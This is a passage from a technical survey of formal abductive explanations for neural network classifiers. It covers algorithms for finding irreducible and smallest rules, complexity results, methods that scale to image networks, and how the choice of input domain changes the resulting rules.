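Ignatiev and colleagues use a different algorithm to find a smallest explanation, based on the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations. It builds up a rule from nothing and learns from each counterexample. If a rule fails, at least one of the features that differ between the counterexample and the instance must be in any sufficient rule, because otherwise the same counterexample would refute that rule too. The algorithm collects these sets of features:

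1. Find a smallest set of features that shares at least one feature with every set collected so far. At the start there are no sets, so this is the empty set.
2. Use the solver to test whether fixing these features is sufficient.
3. If it is, return them.
4. If not, add the set of features on which the counterexample differs from the instance, and go back to step 1.

Here is one possible run for (1, 1, 1, 0). The solver could return other counterexamples, which would change the steps but not the size of the result.

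| Features fixed | Counterexample | Set added |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0, 0) | {x1, x2, x3} |
| x1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | {x2} |
| x2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | {x1, x3} |
| x1, x2 | none | |

After the third row, no single feature occurs in all three sets, so the algorithm has to try two features. It could have tried {x2, x3} first, but (0, 1, 1, 0) would have refuted that rule, and the algorithm would have added the set {x1}.

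The first sufficient set that the algorithm finds is always a smallest one. Any sufficient set must share a feature with every set collected, and the algorithm always tests a smallest set that does so, so no sufficient set can be smaller than the one being tested. However, the algorithm may need exponentially many solver calls, and in every round it must also solve a separate optimization problem to choose the next set.

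### The first experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both algorithms on 12 small tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 samples. For each dataset, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units to at least 92% accuracy. They then tried to explain the network's prediction for every sample within 30 minutes per dataset on a laptop.

With the MILP solver, deletion finished on all 12 datasets and took less than a second per explanation on average. The rules were fairly long, keeping 60.5% of the features on average, with a range from 28.5% for the congressional votes to about 87% for a dataset on types of glass. For one sample in a dataset called "australian", a single feature out of 14 was enough. But nine of the 12 datasets had at least one sample for which the algorithm couldn't drop any feature, so the rule included the entire input.

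The search for smallest explanations finished on nine datasets. The table gives the averages for six of the 12.

| Dataset | Features | Size after deletion | Smallest size | Seconds, deletion | Seconds, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| spect | 22 | 7.31 | 6.44 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 | 5.14 |
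| glass | 9 | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| auto | 25 | 19.99 | not finished | 0.36 | not finished |

Smallest explanations kept 52.6% of the features on average, but this figure leaves out the three datasets on which the search didn't finish. On the nine datasets that both algorithms completed, deletion kept about 58%, so comparing 52.6% with deletion's overall average of 60.5% exaggerates the benefit. Ignatiev and colleagues called the overall advantage of smallest explanations "questionable", and these results support that judgment, because the search typically saves about one condition and can take many times as long.

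They also tried solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logical reasoning with arithmetic. The best of these was faster than the MILP solver on the voting data but slower on most of the other datasets, and it didn't finish on one even with the deletion algorithm.

Predictions on images were much harder to explain. The networks had 15 or 20 hidden units and were trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3. Each image has 784 pixels, so deletion needs 784 solver calls. An explanation took about 53 seconds on average and kept 63.92% of the pixels, or about 500. No solver found a smallest explanation within an hour, and the SMT solvers could not complete a deletion run in that time either.

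Newer solvers and computers have made the method faster, but the rules are still long. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* applies the same encoding to networks with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, trained on 21 tabular datasets. The method explained all 3,755 predictions, taking 0.24 seconds each on average. The rules averaged 19.7 conditions, or roughly 73% of the inputs' average of about 27 features. Rules for ensembles of decision trees trained on the same data averaged only 9.0 conditions. One likely reason is that a tree ensemble can ignore some features entirely, whereas a neural network normally gives every feature at least a small weight. On one dataset with 58 features, the trees used only one.

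*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* reports that replacing some solver calls with quick estimates of each unit's range can cut explanation time by up to 89%. Labbaf and colleagues use the proof that a rule has no counterexample to derive a more general rule.

### Choosing an order for people

Users view a rule with 500 pixels as a picture, and the order of deletion strongly affects how that picture looks. Deleting pixels from the top down produced the rule for a handwritten 3 that gave users no hint of the reason, and it left mostly the bottom part of a 1. Once the top pixels could take any value, most of the others had to stay fixed to keep the network from predicting the rival digit.

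Ignatiev and colleagues then tried two other orders on the same images. One started with the pixels farthest from the centre, because the centre usually contains the most important information. The other removed dark background pixels first, to try to keep the light pixels of the digit. The solver proved all of these rules in the same way, so they are equally correct.

Even with these orders, the explanations for the 1 did not follow its shape. The reason given is that the area of a 1 often lies inside the area of a 3. The light pixels of the 1 are compatible with both digits, so the rule must also include some dark pixels where a 3 would be light. These pixels seem irrelevant to a person looking for the strokes of the digit, but without them the network could classify the image as a 3.

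Choosing an order because its results look sensible is risky. Removing the edges first assumes that the network uses the centre, but the explanation is supposed to show whether it does. Some edge pixels stay in the explanation whatever the order, like the grey ones that revealed which digits were computer-generated in the 2020 experiment. But if an edge pixel belongs to only some of the abductive explanations, an order that starts at the edges tends to remove it, and the user never learns that the network could have relied on it.

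To get smaller rules, later methods base the order on the network instead of on people's expectations. *VeriX* (2022) changes one feature at a time, for example by setting it to 0, and measures how much the network's confidence in its prediction falls. It then tries to delete the least sensitive features first. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) lets each feature vary within a small range while the others stay fixed, and computes a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. It tries to delete features with a high bound first, because changing them does little to lower that score.

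The sensitivity order works well on an applicant with 1 for income and savings and 0.9 for the guarantor and property. The network's sum is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Setting income or savings to 0 lowers the sum by 1, and setting the guarantor or property to 0 lowers it by 0.8. The algorithm therefore deletes the guarantor and property first and returns {x1, x2}, the pair that contributes more to the approval. But for (1, 1, 1, 1), setting any feature to 0 lowers the sum by 1, so all four features tie and the explanation again depends on the order in which the programmer listed them.

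## How large a network can be explained with a guarantee?

Deletion calls a solver once per feature, so its running time depends on how long each call takes. In *Slice and Explain*, Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) timed the method of Ignatiev and colleagues on three networks trained on the 14-feature "australian" dataset, with two, three and four hidden layers of 16 units each. Explaining a fixed set of predictions took 32 seconds with two layers, 150 seconds with three and 6,156 seconds with four. Each explanation required the same number of calls, but every extra layer gave the solver more on/off combinations to rule out.

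### Why the checks are hard

A single counterexample refutes a rule. Deciding whether one exists is a problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". For a ReLU network, the proof can be a list of which hidden units are on and which are off, because fixing these leaves only linear constraints, which a computer can solve quickly. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) uses this argument, citing Sälzer and Lange.

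The question is also NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any question in NP, because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula. Suppose a formula consists of clauses such as "a or b", all of which must be true. For this clause, the unit ReLU(1 − a − b) outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Subtracting all such outputs from the number of clauses gives the number of true clauses, so an input that maximizes this number satisfies the formula if any input does.

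This encoding needs a correction when inputs can be fractional. The clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" can't all be true, but if a and b are both 0.5, all four units output 0. To fix this, add ReLU(0.5 − a) + ReLU(a − 0.5) to the count for each input a. For inputs between 0 and 1, this sum reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when a is 0 or 1, so only a solution of the formula gives the network its highest possible output.

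No known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case on the hardest NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A solver may still finish a check on a particular network in milliseconds, but nobody can guarantee this in advance. Finding an irreducible rule takes one such check per feature, or about 50,000 checks for a photo of 224 by 224 pixels.

Finding a smallest explanation is harder still. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that for ReLU networks this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class that computer scientists believe to be larger than NP. The problem is to decide whether there is a set of at most k features that, when held fixed, keeps the class the same for all values of the other features, whereas a problem in NP has only the "there is" part.

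Choosing the features is hard even when each check is easy. If a rule only has to work when all the other features take one fixed set of values, such as black for every other pixel, a check is a single run of the network. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of features is still NP-complete in this case. Finding the smallest rule that allows a small share of exceptions is also NP-hard.

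An efficient algorithm also can't guarantee a rule close to the smallest size, unless widely held beliefs about complexity classes are wrong. For rules without exceptions, even approximating the smallest size to within a factor slightly below the square root of the number of features (28 for 784 pixels) is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A heuristic may still find short rules for a particular network, but these results explain why most methods aim only for irreducible ones.

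### Cheaper checks over the whole input space

A rough estimate of the output is often enough to settle a check. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* first computes a range for each unit from the ranges in the previous layer. Suppose we test whether we can drop the guarantor (x3) from the rule for the applicant (1, 1, 1, 0). Income and savings are fixed at 1, so h1 is 1. Property is fixed at 0, so x3 + x4 − 1 is between −1 and 0, and h2 is 0. The sum is therefore always 1, so the algorithm can drop x3 without calling the solver.

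The ranges can be too wide because the method treats units as independent even when they share inputs. In one example from the paper, two units compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, where x1 is between 0 and 0.7 and x2 is between 0.2 and 0.5. Their maximums are 1.2 and 0.5, so the method estimates that their sum can reach 1.7. The true maximum is 1.4, because x2 can't be high for one unit and low for the other.

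If the ranges don't settle the check, the method calls the solver and uses the ranges to simplify the constraints. A unit that is always on or always off doesn't need an on/off variable. When we test income for (1, 1, 1, 0), h2 is always 0, so the solver has two cases to check instead of four.

On a network with six layers of eight units, trained on handwritten digits, this reduced the time for explaining 20 images from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds, or about two minutes per image. On a network with four layers of eight units, the time rose from 1,456 to 2,444 seconds. On the larger network, the solver used only 0.13 of the 2,513 seconds, so nearly all the rest went on computing ranges and rewriting constraints, although the paper describes these extra steps as minimal overhead. More efficient code could probably make these steps much faster.

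Queiroz and colleagues simplify the constraints by cutting the range of a feature in half and checking each half separately. A rule is sufficient if neither half contains a counterexample. To check "income and savings, therefore approve", for example, we could cut the ranges of x3 and x4 at 0.5, which gives four pieces. In the piece where both are at most 0.5, h2 is always off, and in the piece where both are at least 0.5, it always equals x3 + x4 − 1, so neither piece needs an on/off variable for h2.

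Each feature they cut doubles the number of pieces, so they cut at most three, chosen at random. With four hidden layers, three cuts reduced the total time by 37% on the "australian" data and by 40% on heart-disease data, but increased it by 19% on a dataset about cars and by 35% on one about hepatitis. With two hidden layers, cutting increased the time on every dataset. Choosing the features at random may be part of the problem, since a cut only helps if it determines the state of some units.

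Both methods return the same rules as the original algorithm, so the rules are still irreducible and hold for every permitted input, but they are no shorter.

### Proofs for small changes to an image

Methods for larger image networks usually give a weaker guarantee. They prove that the class stays the same if each pixel outside the rule changes by at most a small amount ε, rather than taking any value.

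VeriX works this way and tests the least sensitive pixels first. It uses Marabou, a verifier designed for neural networks, instead of a general MILP solver. Its successor, VeriX+, tests pixels in groups and splits a group only when the verifier finds a counterexample. For (1, 1, 1, 0), a single verifier call could free the guarantor and property together. In *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), VeriX+ took about 14 seconds per image on a digit network with 20 hidden units, with an ε of 0.05, and kept 280 of the 784 pixels on average. On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, with an ε of 0.01, it took 185 seconds per image.

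*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds up each check by shrinking the network. The program merges units that behave similarly and replaces their exact outputs with ranges. The smaller network then outputs a range for each class that always includes the original network's score. If the lowest score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest score of every other class, the rule is sufficient for the original network too.

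The loan network shows why this can work. To check "income and savings, therefore approve", we can replace h2 with the range from 0 to 1, without knowing how the guarantor and property determine it. Since h1 is 1, the sum is between 1 and 2, and the network approves.

The ranges may also be too wide to prove a rule that is in fact sufficient. For each pixel, the program therefore works as follows:

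1. Shrink the network and test whether the rule is still sufficient without the pixel. If so, drop the pixel.
2. If not, take a counterexample for the small network and run it through the original network. If the class changes, keep the pixel.
3. If the class doesn't change, the merging caused the false counterexample. Split some of the merged units and test again.

The program starts with 10% of the original units and adds another 10% at each refinement. Bassan and colleagues compared it with ordinary deletion on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photos of objects) and GTSRB (traffic signs). They also compared the rules the two methods had reached when stopped after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds.

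| Dataset | Pixels | ε | Seconds, deletion | Seconds, with merging | Rule size at time limit, deletion | Rule size at time limit, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.01 | 208 | 122 | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 0.01 | 23,504 | 10,235 | 502 | 231 |

They also report 36 seconds for a network that guides taxiing aircraft, compared with the 8,815 seconds that the VeriX paper gave for the same architecture. They didn't rerun VeriX, so some of the difference may come from using a different computer and verifier.

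The ε in these proofs is very small, especially for CIFAR-10, where Bassan and colleagues chose 0.001 because the network was not very robust. Standard image files store 256 levels of brightness, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If the network uses that scale, the proof covers no other photo that such a file can store. Rule size also depends heavily on ε. On MNIST, raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average rule from 59 to 219 pixels, so sizes from papers with different values of ε aren't comparable.

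The rule may also include unnecessary pixels. If someone stops the program early, the rule is sufficient but not necessarily irreducible. Bassan and colleagues prove that the final rule is irreducible, but their proof assumes that the last check, on the full network, is exact. Verifiers can check ReLU networks exactly, but the MNIST and GTSRB networks use the sigmoid, a smooth function, for which the verifier only computes bounds. Some pixels may therefore remain in the final rule only because the bounds were too loose.

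### Freeing many pixels at once

FAME frees many pixels at once, so it doesn't need an order in which to test them. This is risky because features that can be freed individually can't always be freed together. For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), we can free income or the guarantor, but not both, because the network refuses (0, 1, 0, 1).

Boumazouza and colleagues solve this by computing, for each rival class, a linear upper bound on the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. For each pixel, their program calculates the most that changing the pixel within ε can add to each bound. The program can safely free any set of pixels if, for every rival class, these amounts add up to no more than the bound can rise before the rival class might outscore the predicted class.

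In one of their examples, two rival classes have budgets of 10 and 20. The features have these costs:

| Feature | Cost for class 1 (budget 10) | Cost for class 2 (budget 20) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

The program frees C first, because C uses at most 30% of any budget. It can then free A, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing B as well would raise the first total to 12, so B stays in the rule.

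The bounds are loose when every pixel can vary at once. The program therefore assumes that only a limited number vary, frees at most that many, and computes new bounds before trying to free more. The resulting rule is sufficient, but it might still include pixels that a more exact check would remove. On small networks, VeriX+ can remove these pixels afterwards.

On a convolutional network for digits, FAME kept 122 pixels and took 5.6 seconds. With the VeriX+ step added, it kept 114 pixels and took 34 seconds in total, while VeriX+ alone kept 160 and took 57 seconds. The paper says that FAME consistently gives smaller rules, but on one of the two traffic-sign networks it kept 333 features, while VeriX+ alone kept 313.

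The largest test used ResNet-2B, a network with seven main layers and shortcuts between some of them, on CIFAR-10 photos with an ε of 2/255. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory, but FAME finished on all 100 photos, taking about 32 minutes each on a powerful graphics processor. Its first round freed fewer than 6 of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476 on average. The paper also gives an average of 241 for the full procedure and doesn't explain the difference. Depending on which average is used, the rules kept about half or about three quarters of each photo.

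### Networks that are easier to explain

Another option is to choose a model whose structure makes the checks easy. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, so the effect of one feature never depends on another. For these models, Bassan and colleagues compute smallest explanations with a number of checks on the full model that grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

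Suppose a model's score is 1.0 above the threshold for approval, and changing each of four features can lower it by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. We can free the first two features, meaning let them take any value, because together they lower the score by at most 0.5. Freeing any three could lower it by at least 1.1, so no rule with one condition is sufficient. The rule that fixes the last two features is therefore a smallest explanation. The program uses a verifier to bound the effect of each feature until it can put them in order, and then finds how many it can free by repeatedly halving the list.

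On a breast cancer dataset, these rules had 4.0 conditions on average, compared with over 16 for deletion, and took 36 seconds instead of about 635. On the FICO HELOC credit dataset, they had 5.6 conditions, compared with 9.5 for deletion in order of sensitivity, but took 318 seconds instead of 250. When Bassan and colleagues replaced the verifier with a check of 1,000 evenly spaced values of each feature, the method took about 7 seconds on FICO HELOC, but only 25% of its rules were provably sufficient. All these rules cover a neighbourhood of the instance, not the whole input space.

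The price is that an additive model can't represent features that only matter in combination. It can't even reproduce the loan network on 0/1 inputs:

1. It would have to approve (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so their scores would add up to at least twice the threshold.
2. It would have to refuse (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), so their scores would add up to less than twice the threshold.
3. In both pairs, each feature is 1 once and 0 once, so the two totals must be equal, which is a contradiction.

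A network can also learn to produce its own explanations. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, by Bassan and colleagues, adds a second output that scores each feature between 0 and 1, and the features scoring at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the program keeps these features fixed, changes the others and runs the network again. It penalizes the network for changing the class and for long explanations. In the strictest version, the program uses an adversarial attack, which searches for the changes within ε that are most likely to alter the class.

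This works on much larger networks. With ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the explanations for ImageNet photos used only 0.46% of the input, and the network produced them almost instantly. Training it this way reduced its accuracy by 4.7%. An attack with an ε of 0.12 failed on 80.88% of the explanations and showed that the rest, about one in five, were not sufficient.

For the others, the attack found no counterexample, which does not prove that none exists. The two standards can give very different results for anchors. On MNIST, 97.5% of anchors survived the same kind of attack, but in the experiments with merged units, the verifier could prove only 25% sufficient, even for a much smaller ε. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different networks and an unproved rule may still be sufficient.

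### The largest networks with proved rules

The table gives the largest test of each method. "Irreducible" and "smallest" refer to the inputs listed in the third column.

| Method | Largest network or data | Inputs covered | Is the rule sufficient? | Is it minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | 6 layers of 8 units, 784 pixels | all | proved | irreducible |
| Slicing | 4 hidden layers of 16 units, up to 25 features | all | proved | irreducible |
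| Merging units | convolutional network, 1,024 pixels | ε = 0.001 | proved | irreducible if run to the end with exact checks |
| FAME | ResNet-2B, 1,024 pixels | ε = 2/255 | proved | only relative to its bounds |
| Neural additive models | tables of medical and credit data | small neighbourhood | proved | smallest |
| Self-explaining networks | ResNet-50, ImageNet photos | ε = 0.12 | trained for, tested by attack | trained for |

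Which proved result is the largest depends on whether size means the complexity of the architecture or the number of weights. Boumazouza and colleagues describe their rules for ResNet-2B as the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. But ResNet-2B has a little over 100,000 weights, while the CIFAR-10 network in the experiments with merged units has about 4.2 million in one layer, which the paper lists as 32,768 by 128.

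Both are far from the models that companies deploy. ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and has about 25 million weights, and large language models have billions. Explaining one image took between 20 minutes and three hours on average for ResNet-2B and for the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks in the experiments with merged units. The proofs for these networks covered only changes that a person would hardly notice. For rules that hold over the whole input space, the largest network in the table has fewer than 100 hidden units.

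## Over which inputs must the rule hold?

A proof that covers every permitted input and a proof that covers changes of 0.001 to each pixel both establish sufficiency, but over different domains. The domain is the set of inputs over which a rule has to hold. If we call it D, the condition for a set of features X becomes:

for every input x in D: if xi = vi for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

Only inputs in D can now be counterexamples, so a rule that is sufficient over one domain is also sufficient over every subset of it. Narrowing the domain may let us drop conditions and never forces us to add any, but the rule is then guaranteed to hold only for inputs in the narrower domain. The abductive explanations for the applicant (1, 1, 1, 0), who has steady income, savings and a guarantor but no property, depend on the domain as follows.

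| Domain | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|
| all feature combinations | {x1, x2} |
| each feature within 0.4 of its value | {x1}, {x2} |
| each feature within 0.25 of its value | the rule with no conditions |
| 0/1 inputs in which income always comes with savings | {x1} |
| a sample of six applicants | {x1}, {x3} |

### Every combination of features

Ignatiev and colleagues required a rule to hold for every combination of permitted values. Their rules do not depend on any assumption about who applies for a loan, so they still hold for a mistyped form or a kind of customer the bank has never had.

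The objection is that many combinations cannot occur, and the rule needs extra conditions to exclude them. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. In the rule "the patient takes drug A and does not take drug B", the second condition is redundant, because nobody on drug A takes drug B. A solver will still keep it if the classifier gives a different class to an imaginary patient who takes both. No such patient was in the training data, so the model's output for one may be close to arbitrary.

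Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, agree that rules that hold over all combinations of feature values are correct, but can be longer than necessary because they cover impossible inputs. They also consider contrastive explanations "suspect", since the counterexample behind one may describe a person who could not exist.

### A neighbourhood of the instance

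Methods for image networks, such as VeriX, consider only inputs close to the instance. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) calls the resulting rules distance-restricted explanations. Suppose that each feature can differ from the applicant's value by at most ε, while staying between 0 and 1. For (1, 1, 1, 0), property can always stay at 0, which makes h2 = 0, so the worst case depends only on income and savings:

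- If both are free, each can fall to 1 − ε, and h1 can fall to 1 − 2ε. This is still 0.5 at ε = 0.25, so the network approves every input in the neighbourhood and the rule needs no conditions.
- If one of them stays at 1, h1 can fall only to 1 − ε. At ε = 0.4 this is 0.6, so either feature alone is enough.
- If ε is above 0.5, the rule needs both features. At ε = 1 the neighbourhood is the whole input space.

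The rule also depends on how we measure distance. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) gives an example in which the limit applies to the total change across all features. If the loan applicant's features can change by ε in total, h1 can fall to 1 − ε whether income, savings or both are free. The rule then jumps from no conditions to {x1, x2} as ε passes 0.5, so no radius gives a rule with one condition.

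Neighbourhoods are popular because good tools already exist for finding adversarial examples, and these tools can also be used to find explanations. An adversarial example is an input within the neighbourhood that gets a different class. If there is none, the rule with no conditions is sufficient and there are no contrastive explanations. Otherwise, each step of the deletion algorithm searches for an adversarial example with some features fixed. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), an overview of the field, concludes that finding such a rule is as hard as deciding robustness, apart from a factor for the number of features.

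The overview describes the drawback as a loss of global validity, which is easy to overlook in the written rule. At ε = 0.4, "steady income, therefore approve" means "x1 = 1, x2 at least 0.6, x3 at least 0.6 and x4 at most 0.4, therefore approve". The rule looks short only because three of its conditions are in the definition of the domain. The same applies to image rules that keep 120 pixels fixed and allow the others to change by ε. Boumazouza and colleagues call distance-restricted explanations "abductive explanations", so the name doesn't reveal the restriction either.

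If every feature must be 0 or 1 and ε is below 1, there are no other inputs within ε of the applicant, so even a rule with no conditions is sufficient.

### Inputs that obey known constraints

A third choice is to keep the whole input space except the combinations we know to be impossible. Suppose everyone in the bank's market with a steady income also has savings. This removes the four 0/1 inputs with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The counterexample to "steady income, therefore approve" was among them, so income alone is now sufficient for (1, 1, 1, 0). Savings alone is not sufficient, because (0, 1, 1, 0) is still possible and the network refuses it.

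Gorji and Rubin treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. A program can reuse existing methods by treating every impossible input as if it had the class being explained, so that none of them can be a counterexample. They warn against giving impossible inputs the opposite class, which looks more natural but produces the longest rules.

One test used a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries, trained and tested on 6,945 cases. The data recorded a patient's age group as seven yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which is true. Without that constraint, the only rule for one patient had four conditions: not in age group 6, not in age group 7, and one category each for motor response and pupils. With the constraint, there was also a rule with three conditions, which replaced the first two with "in age group 1". Constraints can never make the shortest rule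 longer, since they only remove inputs for which it must hold, but they can increase the number of rules. For one finished game of tic-tac-toe, a tree's decision had 8 rules without constraints, 11 when no square could hold both marks, and 46 when the players also had to take turns.

Someone also has to supply the constraints. Yu and colleagues extract them from a dataset with a program that looks for rules among the features. They report which constraints each explanation used, so that a person who doubts one can check it. This is sensible because a pattern in past data may not hold for new data. A new applicant with a steady income and no savings would break the bank's constraint, and the network would refuse that applicant despite the rule.

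### Preferring the rule that covers more

The shorter rule for the head-injury patient applies to one age group, and the longer rule applies to five. Gorji and Rubin return both because, without further assumptions, they see no reason to prefer brevity to generality. Cooper and Amgoud prefer generality, and constraints give them a good argument for it.

Suppose the bank's only constraint is that every property owner has income and savings. Ten of the 16 possible 0/1 inputs remain, and the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1) has two abductive explanations, {x4} and {x1, x2}. The rule "property, therefore approve" is sufficient only because owners always have the income and savings that the network requires. It covers two of the ten inputs, while "income and savings, therefore approve" covers four, including those two.

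Cooper and Amgoud call explanations like {x4} superfluous. They define a coverage-based explanation as a sufficient rule such that no other sufficient rule covers all the same admissible inputs and at least one more. For (1, 1, 1, 1), only {x1, x2} qualifies. The comparison depends on which inputs a rule covers, not how many, so two rules can both qualify if each covers an input that the other doesn't.

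The reduction can be large. In one of the paper's examples, the model simply outputs its last feature, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least about half of the others are 1. With 21 features, all equal to 1, any 10 of the first 20 form an irreducible explanation, which gives 184,756 explanations. The last feature alone is also an explanation, and it is the only coverage-based one because it covers every input that any of the others covers.

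Two rules can cover the same inputs even though one is easier to read. If every applicant with an income also has savings, {x1} and {x1, x2} cover the same applicants, and both count as coverage-based explanations. Cooper and Amgoud therefore define a minimal version, which excludes {x1, x2}, and a "preferred" version, which also keeps only one rule from each group with equal coverage.

Even the minimal version can be longer than the shortest rule. *Coverage-based explanations for classifiers* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2022) gives an example about admission to a master's course. A computer science degree and a good exam mark are enough for admission, but everyone with that degree has taken classes in programming and algorithms. The coverage-based explanation replaces the degree with those two classes, so it has three conditions instead of two but also applies to students with other degrees.

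PyXAI, a Python library, computes these explanations for random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote. In an example from PyXAI's *Coverage Reasons*, a forest approves an applicant who earns $33,000. "Income above $30,000" and "income above $20,000" are both irreducible explanations, and the library keeps the second because it covers more people. On a credit dataset with 14 features, one coverage-based explanation contained 473 elementary conditions. Most were thresholds on the same few features, and the library could merge them into nine readable conditions.

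Guaranteeing that a rule is as general as possible is computationally hard. To confirm that a rule is coverage-based, a program must find, for each rival rule, an input that disqualifies it. This problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, like the search for a smallest explanation of a ReLU network. Cooper and Amgoud's algorithm starts with any sufficient rule and replaces it with a more general one until none exists, which takes at most as many rounds as there are features. Finding the rule that covers the most inputs is harder still, because a program then has to count them.

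### Only the inputs in a dataset

All these tasks require less computation if the domain is a finite list of inputs. A sample-based explanation is a rule that is sufficient over a dataset, meaning that every row that meets its conditions gets the same class as the instance. To check a rule, a program reads each row and compares its features with the rule's conditions. With m rows and n features, this takes time proportional to m × n, written O(mn), however large the network is. The table compares the computation required.

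| Task | All admissible inputs | m rows and n features |
|---|---|---|
| check that a rule is sufficient | co-NP-complete | O(mn) |
| find an irreducible rule | a polynomial number of NP checks | O(mn) |
| find a coverage-based explanation | a polynomial number of second-level checks | O(m²n²) |
| decide whether a rule with at most k conditions exists | second level | NP-complete |

The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a black box, such as a model that a company lets people query but not inspect. The rows can come from the training data or any other inputs that someone has run through the model.

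In a sample of six applicants, the loan network approves (1, 1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and refuses the three in the next table. To explain why it approves (1, 1, 1, 0), we list the features on which each refused applicant differs from this one.

| Refused applicant | Features that differ |
|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | x1, x3, x4 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | x1, x2, x3, x4 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | x1, x3 |

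A rule excludes a refused applicant if it includes at least one feature from that applicant's row. Income and the guarantor both appear in every row, so {x1} and {x3} are each sufficient over the sample.

*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) uses this table to find an irreducible rule in O(mn) time, where Cooper and Amgoud's method took O(mn²). The algorithm is a form of deletion that uses counts instead of a solver. For each row, it counts the differing features that are still in the rule, and here the counts start at 3, 4 and 2. Removing a feature lowers the count of every row that contains it, and the feature has to stay if any count would reach 0. In the order x1, x2, x3, x4, the algorithm drops income and savings, keeps the guarantor and drops property, which leaves "guarantor, therefore approve". In the reverse order,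 it returns "steady income, therefore approve".

They call sample-based abductive explanations "optimistic" because adding a row can make a sufficient rule insufficient, but never the reverse. If we add the refused applicant (1, 0, 0, 0) to the sample, income alone is no longer sufficient, and the rule must also include savings or the guarantor. A sample can also make features look sufficient when the model ignores them. In one of their examples, a decision tree trained on seven rows tests only the first feature, yet over those rows the second and fourth features together are also an irreducible explanation.

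The experiments covered 30 datasets with 1,000 to over a million rows and 10 to 250 features. Finding one irreducible rule took at most 71.3 seconds, and finding a smallest rule took at most 66.8 seconds, even though the latter problem is NP-hard. Neither time includes first computing all the contrastive explanations, which took more than 250 seconds on seven datasets and almost nine hours on the slowest. The rules explained the labels recorded in the datasets, not a model's predictions, so the experiments show that the algorithms are fast but not how well they explain a network.

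### Short rules from a sample

*Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) presents CovAXp, a compromise between deletion and the search for a smallest rule. CovAXp builds a rule one feature at a time, giving priority to the feature that excludes the most rows of other classes, with a small bonus if many rows of the instance's own class share the instance's value for that feature. It skips any feature that would make an earlier condition redundant, and it backtracks when it cannot continue. For the loan applicant, it would choose the guarantor, because having one excludes all three refused applicants, and all three approved applicants have one.

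They tested it on random forests trained on 35 datasets, with ten predictions from each dataset and up to 10,000 training rows as the sample. The table gives averages over the 322 predictions that all the methods could explain within the time limit. "FastAXp" is the O(mn) algorithm from 2025.

| Method | Conditions | Seconds | Slowest, in seconds | Other-class rows excluded | Same-class rows covered |
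|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 4.16 | 62.0 | 600 (time limit) | 96% | 26% |
| Smallest rule | 2.36 | 1.36 | 215.89 | 100% | 10% |
| FastAXp | 3.44 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 100% | 5% |
| CovAXp | 2.48 | 0.11 | 1.07 | 100% | 13% |

CovAXp's rule was larger than the smallest one for only 36 of the 350 predictions. According to the paper's conclusion, CovAXp's rules are 10% larger on average, but the averages in the table differ by only about 5%.

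The perfect scores for excluding other classes were guaranteed, because the programs built the rules from the same rows used to score them. Anchors selected its rules using other samples it generated, so this comparison favours the other three methods. The rules also cover few of the rows they could apply to. CovAXp's rules covered about one in eight rows of the same class, half as many as anchors' rules. Measuring how often such rules are right on new inputs requires a separate test on held-out data.

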